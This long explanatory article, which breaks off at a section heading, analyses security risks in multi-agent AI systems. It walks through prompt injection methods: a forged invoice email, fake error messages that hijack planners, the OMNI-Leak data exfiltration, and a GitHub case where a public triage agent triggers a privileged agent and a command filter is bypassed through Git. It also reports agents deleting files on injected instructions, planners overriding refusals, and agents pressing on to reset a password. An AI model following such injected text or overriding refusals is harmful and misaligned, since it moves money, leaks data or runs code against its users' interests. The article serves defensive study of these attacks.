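# Security between cooperating AI agents: how a planning agent and tool-using agents can share work without sharing a compromise

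## How planning and tool agents divide work and share state

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent.

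Many systems now split a job between several agents. A planner, which developers often call the orchestrator, breaks the user's request into steps and decides which agent acts next. Each tool agent does one kind of work, such as searching an inbox, querying a database or running code. The reasons for the split are largely practical. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the Microsoft Research system of that name, compares the split to object-oriented programming. A developer can add or remove a web-browsing agent without rewriting the others, and the planner chooses between a handful of agents instead of the dozens of possible actions a single agent would face.

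Two standards support much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and call outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) gives agents, often from different vendors, a common way to find one another and hand over tasks.

When agents divide the work, the evidence is also divided among them. The agent with access to the bank account may never receive the email that named the payee, and much of the security risk in these systems comes from this missing information.

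### One request, traced twice

Suppose an office assistant consists of a planner and two tool agents. The retrieval agent can only read the inbox. The payment agent can move money but has no access to the inbox. All three write to a task ledger, a running list of jobs, each with an ID, a task, an owner and a status. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematical research, uses the same four fields.

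The user asks the planner to pay this week's invoices. The planner writes two rows in the ledger, one for finding the invoices and one for paying them, and asks the retrieval agent for every invoice since Monday, with supplier, amount and account number. The retrieval agent searches the inbox and finds one invoice from a printing company and one from a caterer. It returns two short records with a note that the search is complete, and marks its row as done. The planner reads the ledger and sends both records to the payment agent. That agent pays each supplier through the bank, enters the two confirmations in the ledger and reports back. The planner tells the user that both suppliers have been paid.

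Suppose the inbox contains one more email, which appears to come from the caterer. It mentions the unpaid invoice and says that the firm has changed banks and that the user's accounts department has approved the new details. The new account belongs to an attacker. The user makes the same request, and the planner sends the same first message. The retrieval agent now reads three emails, treats the third as a correction to the second, and returns a record for the caterer containing the attacker's account number. Every later message has the same form as before, and the two ledgers end up almost identical.

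| ID | Task | Owner | Status, clean inbox | Status, one hostile email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find this week's invoices | Retrieval agent | Done: printer £480, caterer £1,150 | Done: same amounts, new account number for the caterer |
| 2 | Pay them | Payment agent | Done: two payments sent | Done: two payments sent |

The number arrived in the inbox as a stranger's claim, but the payment agent received it as a field in an order from the planner. When untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction because one agent passed it to another, the process can fairly be called "boundary laundering". A cruder version of the attack hides a command in the invoice itself. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, describes a finance assistant that reads such an invoice and replaces the supplier's bank account with the attacker's.

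*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of how often this would work. It attacked an open-source banking assistant in which a supervisor routes requests to agents for accounts, transactions and payments. The attacker could write a note on one invoice, and the user then asked for help paying it. In the run that came closest to succeeding, the assistant selected the attacker as payee, filled in a payment method and asked the user to confirm. The run ended there because the test script had no further user messages, so it is unknown whether a hurried user would have approved the payment. In the main evaluation, four automated attack tools made three attempts each at this scenario, and none of the twelve attempts moved any money.

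Agents sometimes detect fraudulent requests themselves. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, describes a case in which an email from a team's treasurer asked for a configuration update. The agent compared the email's values with five other local sources, which all agreed with each other but not with the email, and flagged the message as likely business email fraud.

### Arrangements of agents and forms of shared state

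*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes three common ways to arrange agents. In the simplest, agents take turns in an order that the developer fixed at the start. In the second, a central planner picks the next agent at every step, based on what earlier agents reported. The third, which the invoice assistant uses, adds a ledger outside the conversation that the planner consults and revises. In all three, each agent receives a partial history of what the others did.

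In Magentic-One, the planner uses a ledger to direct the other agents. It first fills a task ledger with known facts, facts to look up, facts to derive and educated guesses, and then writes a plan. At each step it checks whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress, then decides which agent should act next and with what instruction. Once the count of stalled rounds exceeds two, the planner revises the ledger and writes a new plan. When Fourney and colleagues replaced this planner with one that only picked the next agent, performance on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for AI assistants, fell by 31%. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep ledgers, even if they add security risks. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a later planner-and-ledger system that also asks the user to approve each new plan.

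The answers to the last two questions set the system's control flow, which is the set of agents and tools it calls and the order in which it calls them. Data flow is the path that content takes through those calls, for instance from an email into the account-number field of a payment. In the invoice example, the hostile email only had to change one value in the data flow. The control flow stayed the same, because the user wanted payments and the planner was going to call the payment agent anyway. A different email might make the planner call an agent that the task never needed, which is control-flow hijacking. Designs such as CaMeL, which fixes the plan in code before any agent reads the inbox, have to protect both flows, because fixing the calls and their order doesn't by itself stop an email from changing who gets paid.

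Shared state is anything that several agents read and write, including the ledger, message history, long-term memory, files and code repositories. These differ mainly in how long a hostile entry lasts. Magentic-One's agents clear their contexts whenever the planner revises the plan, so text in the message history may last only minutes. A false supplier record in long-term memory could still be there for next month's invoices. Closing one channel may shift the spread of hostile content to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on experiments with agents that had misaligned goals in their system prompts. When researchers disabled the dedicated memory, some of the agents passed those goals on through shared files.

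A tool agent's reply has two parts, which Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. The data is the content, in this case the invoice records. The metadata is the status report, such as "search complete" or an error message. The planner uses the data to fill in its next instruction and the metadata to decide what that instruction should be, so a false status report can redirect the whole system. The same agent writes both parts after reading the same emails. The planner also may not receive the original text. *AgentX* (2025) describes agents in Magentic-One as sharing their reflections on what a tool returned, but not the rest of their context. An email written to look like an error message can therefore reach the planner as the tool agent's own report of an error. Triedman and colleagues built their hijacking experiments on this weakness.

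### Instructions and data as the same kind of text

Prompt injection means placing text in content that an AI system reads so that the system follows an attacker's instructions. The name dates from 2022 and deliberately refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes a command to a database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks the comparison misleads people. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can stop the attack by keeping the two apart. A language model has no such division. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token.

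Developers use special tags to mark which text came from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give each source a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these tags work. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which tag surrounded a piece of text. When they put user tags around text written in the style of a model's private reasoning, the probes still scored it as 85% reasoning and 2% user text, so the style had overridden the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

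This is strong evidence that tags alone are a weak boundary. It does not cover the caterer's email, which need not contain an instruction. The email falsely claims that the bank has changed and that someone has approved the change. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make the same argument against treating prompt injections as "instructions hidden in data". They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, with one version falsely claiming an authorisation, and ran two widely used injection detectors over 8,400 of them. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

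They also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without blocking some honest requests, because a false claim can always take the same form as a true one. An email saying that a supplier has changed banks, for example, may be true. But the argument assumes that the agent has no independent way to check, and for payments there usually is one, such as a supplier register or a phone call to a number that did not come from the email. The argument is therefore stronger as a case against judging messages by their text than as a case against letting agents handle payments.

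### Who the attacker is and what counts as spread

The attacker in the invoice example is an outsider with an email account. They cannot type into the user's chat, alter any agent's software or log in to the bank. Triedman and colleagues make similar assumptions. Their agents are benign, and the adversary controls only web pages or files that the agents might read.

Small differences in an attacker's access matter a lot. In the invoice test by Zhou and colleagues, the attack tool wrote one note and got back only an acknowledgement. In their group-chat tests, it could post up to ten messages and read each reply, so it could use an agent's reasons for refusing to try a different approach. Stronger attackers can write directly to shared memory or control one of the agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of authorisation in multi-agent systems, lists the compromised sub-agent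 as a separate threat because the damage depends on how much authority that agent holds beyond its task.

An agent is compromised if an attacker can steer its output or actions, whether or not anyone has altered its software. The retrieval agent is compromised once it returns the wrong account number, even though inspecting its code would reveal no problem.

An attack has spread once it changes what another agent does, or leaves an entry in shared state on which another agent will act. A hostile email that the retrieval agent reads and reports as suspicious has not spread. The wrong payee in the banking assistant need not have involved any spread, since the payment agent there retrieves invoices itself. The invoice example separates the agent that reads from the agent that pays, so an attack has to pass from one to the other. Whether that helps depends on whether anything checks what the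 first agent sends to the second.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* gave this problem its name in computer security. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it sufficient and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

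The compiler had the right to access the billing file and the customer did not, but the compiler could not indicate whose authority it was using for which purpose. Hardy writes that it "serves two masters". Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having access to that file.

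A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a party who lacks it. The payment agent closely fits this definition because the company gives it permission to move money, but the account number comes from whoever wrote the last email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which the user asked only for a summary of invoices. The planner reads an email that requests a payment and hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the task's read-only limit. The bank's software then verifies the caller's genuine credential and has no way to detect that an email prompted the call.

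The trick also works between two agents. Zhou and colleagues set up an office platform where one agent, Morty, served an ordinary group chat and another, Meeseeks, held a confidential memo on a company takeover. The attacker was a group member with no access to Meeseeks. Morty refused the first requests and asked for proof of clearance. The attacker then pasted in a quotation, supposedly from the project lead, granting clearance. Morty accepted it without checking and, on the attacker's next prompt, asked Meeseeks for the figures without mentioning who wanted them or that there had been any dispute. Meeseeks supplied all three, and Morty posted them to the group. The attack succeeded in only one of twelve attempts in the main evaluation, but it shows how an agent's well-founded suspicion can be lost when it passes a request to another agent.

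Hardy's compiler had a complete fix, but David C doubts that language models have one. David C calls them "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit what a confused model can do. David C endorses a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the invoice run, because invoices come from outsiders, who have no right to spend the company's money. Something other than the model, such as a supplier register or a person, has to restore the authority to pay.

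### Least privilege and provenance

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its current task needs. Fourney and colleagues called for it after an incident with their own agents that involved no attacker. A configuration error had stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. The agents kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password.

Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at several levels, from the tools an agent has available down to the arguments of a single call. The invoice assistant already limits each agent's tools, because the retrieval agent cannot pay and the payment agent cannot read email. Those limits don't address the swapped account number, but a limit on arguments would, by letting the payment agent pay only accounts on an approved supplier list. Delegation needs a limit too. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design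 for passing permissions between agents, lets each handover narrow the authority that the user granted but never widen it. Limiting access can also make fraud harder to detect. *ClawSafety*'s agent caught the fraud by comparing the email with five other sources it could access, and a payment agent with minimal access may have nothing to compare.

Part of what the payment agent lacks is provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it may go, and checking both before any consequential call. In the invoice example, the first map shows nothing wrong, because the user authorised the planner and the planner authorised the payment agent. Only the second would show that the caterer's account number came from an unverified email.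 A tool agent that summarises three emails into two records loses that link unless the software around it stores the link separately.

### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends heavily on how researchers define that goal. Zhou and colleagues required a completed transaction to the attacker, so they counted the run in which the banking assistant chose the wrong payee and asked for confirmation as a failure. Triedman and colleagues, whose attacks aimed to run malicious code, altered the code-execution agent to write a unique marker when it would have run the code, and they counted the markers. The percentages are not directly comparable because only Zhou and colleagues required the harm to be completed.

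Averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. The four attack tools in *GreyZone* succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of their runs, but 28 of the 46 scenarios never produced a success and seven produced one every time.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes. In the invoice example, an assistant that ignored all email would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would not pay any legitimate invoices. A defence can also reduce utility in less obvious ways. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 emails containing injections to two models, Llama 3.3 and a version of it with extra training to resist injection, and told both to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any email on an attacker's behalf, so both had an attack success rate of zero. That rate does not capture the difference in how many injections they flagged, which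 was 89.8% for the original and 54.6% for the hardened version.

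## Experiments that hijacked planners through tool agents' reports

The hostile email in the invoice example changed one value but not the sequence of calls. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues published experiments on attacks that change the sequence. In these tests, the user asks for something harmless, such as help with a file or a web page. The system includes an agent that can run code, though the request doesn't require running any. The attacker controls only the file or page, and succeeds if the system runs the attacker's code. On an ordinary computer, that code may be able to read the user's files or install software.

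### A hijack as a change in the action trace

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means the first can pass messages or work to the second. As the system handles a request, it moves around this graph and produces an action trace, the ordered list of what its agents did.

Write the trace of an honest run as (a₁, …, aₙ), and suppose that an agent reads the attacker's content at step k. In a hijacked run the trace becomes (a₁, …, aₖ, b₁, …, bₘ). The first k actions are the same as before. The attacker's content has replaced everything after them, the suffix, with a sequence that leads to the attacker's goal. For a user who wants a summary of a web page, k is 2:

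| Step | Honest run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner asks the web agent to open the page | Same |
| 2 | Web agent opens the page | Same |
| 3 | Web agent returns a summary | Web agent reports an error and a way to fix it |
| 4 | Planner answers the user | Planner sends the fix to the code agent |
| 5 | | Code agent runs it |

Under this definition, a check on the user's request or the planner's first plan will miss the hijack, because it begins only after step k. The new suffix can use only arrows already in the graph, so if no path leads from the agent that reads web pages to an agent that runs code, no web page can produce this trace. Developers therefore determine part of the risk when they choose which agents to connect.

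By this definition, the invoice fraud counts as a hijack only if the trace records the account number as part of the payment.

### How a fake error reaches the planner

The attacker's file or page opens normally, but its text is written to look like a program's error message. According to this text, the real content is unavailable and running some code will solve the problem.

The tool agent that opened the file now has to report to the planner. If it relays the text faithfully, it will report an error and the suggested fix. That describes the text accurately but misinforms the planner about the file, which opened without trouble. The tool agent has run nothing and has kept to its job, so it would probably pass a safety test that covered only its own actions.

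The planner treats the report as a genuine status message. It has a request to complete, an error blocking it, and an agent that can run code, so calling that agent looks like ordinary troubleshooting. The code agent then runs the code because the order comes from the planner, which it is supposed to obey.

The attack can work while every agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It depends on the planner continuing to try after an error, which developers design planners to do because real files and websites often fail. The Magentic-One agents showed the same persistence without an attacker when they tried to reset a password after a failed login.

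The planner may have only the tool agent's report, but the ordinary software that opened the file has a record that the operation succeeded. If that software sent its status code directly to the planner, the planner would at least have evidence that contradicts the report. This wouldn't help against a page that contains a different reason to run code, such as a claim that the content needs unpacking first.

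### What the 2025 experiments measured

Triedman and colleagues tested five orchestrators from three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ran each attack variant ten times. Averaged over the four models, the web attack succeeded in 45 to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. It succeeded in 58 to 90% of trials with GPT-4o alone, and some pairings of model and orchestrator ran the attacker's code every time. Templates from earlier work on prompt injection succeeded in 0 to 1% of trials.

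The paper's summary gives web averages of 58, 64 and 58% for the three AutoGen orchestrators, but its model-by-model results average about 67, 70 and 77%. The summary appears to have swapped the figures for web pages and local files. If so, the web attack was stronger on AutoGen than the headline range suggests. Ten trials is also a small sample, so a variant that succeeded in all ten could still have a true success rate of 75%.

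Other combinations rarely worked. Attacks through local files succeeded in only 3% of trials on MetaGPT. The same general method can almost always succeed in one system and almost never in another, so a developer can't judge a particular product's risk from an average across frameworks. The weak results also don't show that MetaGPT has a defence. An attack can fail because a framework handles files in an unusual way, and an attacker who learned how it handles them might do better.

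All four models date from 2024, so the percentages describe systems that few developers would now build. Newer models do much better on at least some tests. With no defenses in place, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rates of 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5 on a multi-agent benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. The mechanism remains more relevant than the percentages, because planners still act on reports that they can't check.

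### Refusals that did not stop the system

In some runs, an agent recognised the code as harmful and the system ran it anyway. This can happen because these frameworks send a refusal to the planner as a message, just like a search result or an error. The software does not require the planner to stop, and the agent that refused cannot block the other agents' actions, so the planner can treat the refusal as a failed step and try another route.

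Such runs matter to anyone who relies on safety training. When a model refuses a harmful request in a chat, the request goes no further because no other agent is there to carry it out. In a team of agents, a refusal protects the user only if the planner respects it or ordinary code halts the run in response.

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) tested teams of GPT-4o agents with harmful requests and describes a planner overriding a sub-agent's refusal as a "critical but infrequent" failure. In a significant share of the successful attacks, no agent recognised the request as harmful or refused it. The study also found that Magentic-One's planner tended to carry out a finished plan step by step without reconsidering whether the overall goal was harmful. A rule that stops the system after any refusal would be easy to add, but it would have no effect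 on runs in which no agent refuses.

In another run that Triedman and colleagues describe, the agents found a hostile file unprompted. A user can therefore be exposed without naming a hostile file or visiting a hostile page, because agents that explore a folder in search of something useful choose what to read. An attacker may only need to leave a file where agents are likely to look, such as a downloads folder or a shared drive.

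A report can also mislead the planner by leaving something out. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python advice from a local page that also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first, fetched the page independently, confirmed the title, headings and nine requested topics, and carried out the same deletion. The planner, running on the model Minimax-M3, accepted both responses and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the missing file.

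The verifier failed here because it was exposed to the same hostile page as the agent it was checking. It also checked the content of the answer, which was correct, but neither answer mentioned the harmful deletion. Comparing the two agents' accounts of the page could not have revealed the deletion, but a log of commands kept by ordinary software would have recorded it.

### OMNI-Leak and the privileged user

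Many business systems don't include an agent that can run code. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) examined a more ordinary system, in which a planner directs a database agent that turns questions into database queries and a notification agent that sends emails. The database holds a public table of employees and a private table with their US social security numbers, which the attacker wants to obtain.

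The system sensibly limits the database agent to data that its current user is allowed to read. If the user lacks the right privileges, the agent can't open the private table or even detect that it exists, so an attacker logged in as that user can't reach the table by tricking the agent.

So the attacker leaves a hostile entry in the public table and waits. The tests put it in the field for department names. Naik and colleagues don't specify how it would get there, but mention a junior employee with permission to add records, or a customer complaint that the company files automatically. The rest of the attack happens when a privileged user asks an innocent question, such as which department somebody works in:

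1. The planner passes the question to the database agent, which reads the public table and the hostile entry in it.
2. The database agent follows the entry and retrieves the social security numbers, which it is now allowed to read.
3. It returns the numbers to the planner with a statement that someone must send them to a certain email address.
4. The planner passes the numbers and the address to the notification agent, which sends the email.

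This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with an extra step. Access control worked as designed throughout, since a privileged user was using the system. The notification agent had no access to the database and the database agent had no access to email, so neither could have leaked the data alone, and the attacker needed the planner to connect them.

In both OMNI-Leak and the 2025 fake-error attack, the planner turns a tool agent's report into an order to an agent that the request didn't need. Before that, the file agent in the 2025 attack only had to repeat what it had read, while the database agent in OMNI-Leak has to do something wrong itself by opening the private table. That gives a defender one more place to stop OMNI-Leak. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran each agent under CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from changing an agent's plan, none of five attempts at OMNI-Leak succeeded.

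### How often the data leaked

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions: one for an attacker who knows the names of the private table and its columns and can supply the exact database command, and one for an attacker who doesn't know those names. They tried every version with five innocent questions on three sizes of database, ten times each, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as a success only if the complete data reached the right address. Data sent to a mistyped address counted as a failure, so the success rates leave out some real leaks.

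They report the expected number of user queries for one successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. A lower number means a more vulnerable system. They also tested a system without the notification agent, where the attacker's goal was to copy the private data into the public table. These are the results for the medium database, which has 20 employees:

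| Model for all agents | Email the data, table names known | Email the data, names unknown | Copy to public table, names known | Copy to public table, names unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 | 8 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 | 3 | 41 |
| o4-mini | No success | No success | 59 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success | 9 | 450 |

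Hiding the table names made the email attack harder but never came close to preventing it for the three vulnerable models. Database size made little consistent difference. o4-mini leaked once in its 3,000 email runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Claude resisted every email attack, but that resistance didn't carry over to the copying task. When the table names were known, it copied the private data about once in nine queries. In the logs of the email tests, Claude's database agent often described the hostile entry as a malicious injection and ignored it. In an example from the copying tests, it treated a similar entry as a real obstacle and tried to get around it. Naik and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the model to notice phishing, for which a strange email address is a strong cue, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

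The attacks also made the agents less accurate on innocent questions. On the same database, with the table names unknown, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of these questions correctly without an attack and 64.6% during one. The accuracy of o4-mini fell from 100% to 84%, although no data leaked. A company might discover an attack through the wrong answers before it noticed a leak, if someone investigated why a simple question about departments had failed.

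Naik and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in 500 could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days. That is correct if each employee asks one question a day. But the attack needs a user with access to the private table, and most companies would not give that to all 100 employees. All five test questions were also about departments, the field that contained the hostile entry, and a question about office locations might not retrieve it. Exposure could therefore take much longer than five days, although an attacker who can add one hostile record can often add several.

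### A weak tool agent under a strong planner

If developers can afford only one expensive model, OMNI-Leak is evidence against using it for the planner, even though the planner makes the decisions. Naik and colleagues combined their most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude as the planner and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, an attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries, depending on the database and the version of the attack, which is not much safer than using GPT-4.1 mini throughout. With the roles reversed, the attacker's best result was one success in 84 queries, and in most conditions no attack succeeded.

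This happened because the weaker database agent paraphrased the hostile entry before passing it on, which hid the entry's purpose. Claude's behaviour as a database agent suggests that it could have recognised the original, but as the planner it received only the paraphrase. The retrieval agent's record similarly removed the link between the caterer's account number and a stranger's email.

This complicates the paper's recommendation to put a monitor or filter at every step, including the messages between agents. A monitor that reads only what the database agent sends to the planner would be in the same position as Claude. One that reads the database records before any agent does would have a better chance. So would one that compares the agent's commands with the user's question, because a question about departments gives no reason to open a table of social security numbers.

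### Whether hijacking differs in kind from prompt injection

Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as different in kind from indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives through content an agent reads. They say ordinary injection makes the reading agent misbehave, whereas hijacking can work even when that agent still does its task as intended, because it exploits the way the system passes control from one agent to the next. The new attack succeeded in roughly half of trials and the old injection templates in almost none, which seems to support their distinction.

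The claim is hard to sustain under the usual definition of prompt injection, because the paper's attack templates contain instructions addressed to agents. Other researchers have mostly classed the templates as prompt injection. The security firm Trail of Bits, which rebuilt the attack with Google's agent toolkit, calls it a variant of prompt injection in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). Naik and colleagues call their own attack a single indirect prompt injection, even though it steers three agents.

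The gap in success rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares a new attack designed for these systems with old ones that were not. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on a single agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After a red team developed attacks for that model, the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks it had not been developed on. Tailoring an attack to its target can therefore produce a gap of 70 percentage points without a planner or a second agent, so the near-zero baseline in the 2025 paper may show only that the old templates were weak.

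One of the paper's own transcripts supports this doubt. In the AutoGen run where a refusal turned into execution, the hostile content came from one of the older injection templates, so the most striking failure of coordination didn't require the new attack. OMNI-Leak adds another reason for doubt. Some of its attacks claim that the request is blocked until the data has been sent, much like the fake error. Others invoke a company policy or demand a fixed output format. Only the blocking attacks ever worked on o4-mini, but appeals to policy did better than blocking attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash in every condition. If false obstacles had special power over planners, one would expect them to work more consistently.

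There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a message from another agent gets past defences that would have stopped the same message from elsewhere. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware when the request came by three different routes. Seventeen did so when a user asked directly, and 15 when the request was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. All 18 did so when another agent passed it on, including the three that had resisted the hidden document. The payload was the same by every route, which allows a comparison that the older templates can't provide. The extra effect is small, because most of the models were already vulnerable by every route. Each route also used its own system prompt, so the route was not the only thing that changed.

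The name matters in practice because a developer who treats hijacking as just prompt injection might test each agent separately, find that each resists, and conclude that the system is safe. But a tool agent can pass such a test by honestly reporting the fake error, and the planner can then cause harm by acting on the report. Hijacking seems best described as a form of prompt injection whose success depends on the whole system, which is a reason to test the whole system for it.

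Adding agents does not always make an attack easier. Naik and colleagues ran the copying attack on a database agent alone and then with a planner above it. On the medium database, when the attacker didn't know the table names, adding the planner raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from one in 250 queries to one in 46. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from one in 30 to one in 41. When the attacker knew the table names, the planner made little difference for either model.

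## The Google repository where a public agent could trigger a privileged one

The experiments described so far ran on systems that researchers had set up to attack. In June 2026, Dan Lisichkin of the security firm Pillar Security reported a similar weakness in agents that Google was using for its own work. These agents helped run the public code repository of the Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, a toolkit that many teams use to build their own agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), published on 3 August, gives the details. Malicious code in the toolkit could reach everyone who installs it, which security researchers call a supply-chain compromise.

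### Two tiers of agents

The repository is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Either can start a workflow, an automated job that runs on a temporary machine called a runner. Google had put AI agents in several of these workflows.

The public tier included a triage agent that ran when somebody opened a pull request. Its three tools let it read the pull request, add a label and post a comment. Giving it little power made sense because its job was to read text from strangers.

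The privileged tier had two agents. One followed instructions that maintainers wrote in comments, and the other reviewed pull requests. A maintainer started either one by posting a comment that began with a fixed mention of the agent. A separate workflow, the dispatcher, watched for these comments, checked who had posted them and started the right agent. Both agents held a token, a credential valid for the length of the job, that let them write to issues and pull requests but not change the code.

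Outsiders were therefore supposed to reach only the weak agent. No planner passed reports between the tiers, and a diagram of the system might well have shown no arrow between them. But the triage agent posted its output as comments, and the dispatcher acted on instructions in comments.

### How an outsider's text passed the check

The attack has four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request. Its description asks the triage agent to post a comment that opens with the mention.
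2. The triage agent posts the comment from its account, adk-bot.
3. The dispatcher finds the mention, checks that adk-bot is a collaborator on the project, and starts the privileged agent.
4. The privileged agent follows the rest of the comment, which the outsider wrote.

In Lisichkin's tests of the second step, the triage agent at first ignored the request, apparently because its instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the comment as a step that the guidelines required. Like the file agent that relays a fake error, the triage agent could start the attack while appearing to do its normal work.

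The third step worked because the ADK team had tied the agent to an ordinary GitHub user account with collaborator status, rather than to one of the separate identities that GitHub provides for automated software and labels as bots. The team had created a personal access token for the account, which lets software act as that user.

Flutter, another Google project, has a dispatcher with the same name, and its code shows what such a check can look like. It accepts a comment only if the sender is a "User", the text begins with the mention, and the author is an owner, member or collaborator. An account like adk-bot would meet all three conditions, but an account that GitHub labels as a bot would fail the first.

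The check on adk-bot established which account had posted the comment, but the maintainers needed to know who had decided that the privileged agent should run. As long as every collaborator account belonged to a person, identifying the account was usually enough to identify who had made that decision. That stopped being true when the team gave a collaborator account to an agent that reads strangers' text. The agent became a confused deputy and posted an outsider's words with a collaborator's badge beside them.

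A GitHub safeguard against endless loops could have stopped the public agent from triggering the privileged one. Each workflow run gets a temporary token, GITHUB_TOKEN, and according to GitHub's documentation, most actions taken with this token do not start further workflows. A comment posted with it would not have triggered the dispatcher. But adk-bot used a personal access token, which the rule doesn't cover, so its comments could start new runs.

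In the hijacking experiments, the attacker had to mislead a planner, and a better model might have detected the deception. The dispatcher is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, so a better model would not have helped at that step. The only models that could have stopped this attack were the triage agent, which had already accepted the request as routine, and the privileged agent, which received it as a collaborator's order.

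### What the privileged agent could do

Lisichkin first had the privileged agent list its tools. The team had meant the agent to work only through a GitHub server that offers a restricted set of operations. But they had left the setting that limits its built-in tools blank, so it could also run any command on the runner. An attacker could extract the job's token this way and use it to perform operations that the server did not offer.

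The token's permission to write to issues let it edit other people's comments. Its permission to write to pull requests let it submit and dismiss reviews and change who had been asked for one. Lisichkin at first thought these permissions were fairly weak.

Lisichkin built a longer attack from these permissions. The attacker first earns some trust with genuine contributions, then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code, and waits until a maintainer asks a colleague to review it. The attacker then opens a second pull request that contains the prompt injection. The privileged agent edits the maintainer's comment on the first pull request, so that the maintainer seems to like the change and to be asking for an automated check. Posing as that check, the agent submits a favourable review, then withdraws the request for a human review and labels the change as approved. The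 pull request would then appear to have passed review, though a person would still have to merge the code.

### The second path and the exposed credentials

Over the weekend after Lisichkin found the first flaw, the ADK team added another pair of agents with the same weakness. An analysis agent ran whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and commented on some of them. A fix agent wrote code to resolve an issue and opened a pull request, but only after a trusted person posted a particular command. The analysis agent also commented as adk-bot. A hostile issue could make it post the command, which the check would accept for the same reason as before.

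This time the attacker could gain much more, because the fix agent's runner held three lasting credentials: adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key, and the key to a service account, which software uses to log in to Google Cloud. The only barrier was a filter on the agent's commands, which rejected certain special characters and allowed only commands that began with Git or GitHub's command-line tool. But Git can launch other programs, and the filter did not examine files the agent wrote, so the agent could write a script and have Git run it. An attacker could also misuse the personal access token without evading the filter, because the two permitted programs already ran with it.

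This path put credentials on the attacker's server without a maintainer having to approve, merge or read anything. The first path ended in an attempt to deceive a person.

### What Lisichkin demonstrated

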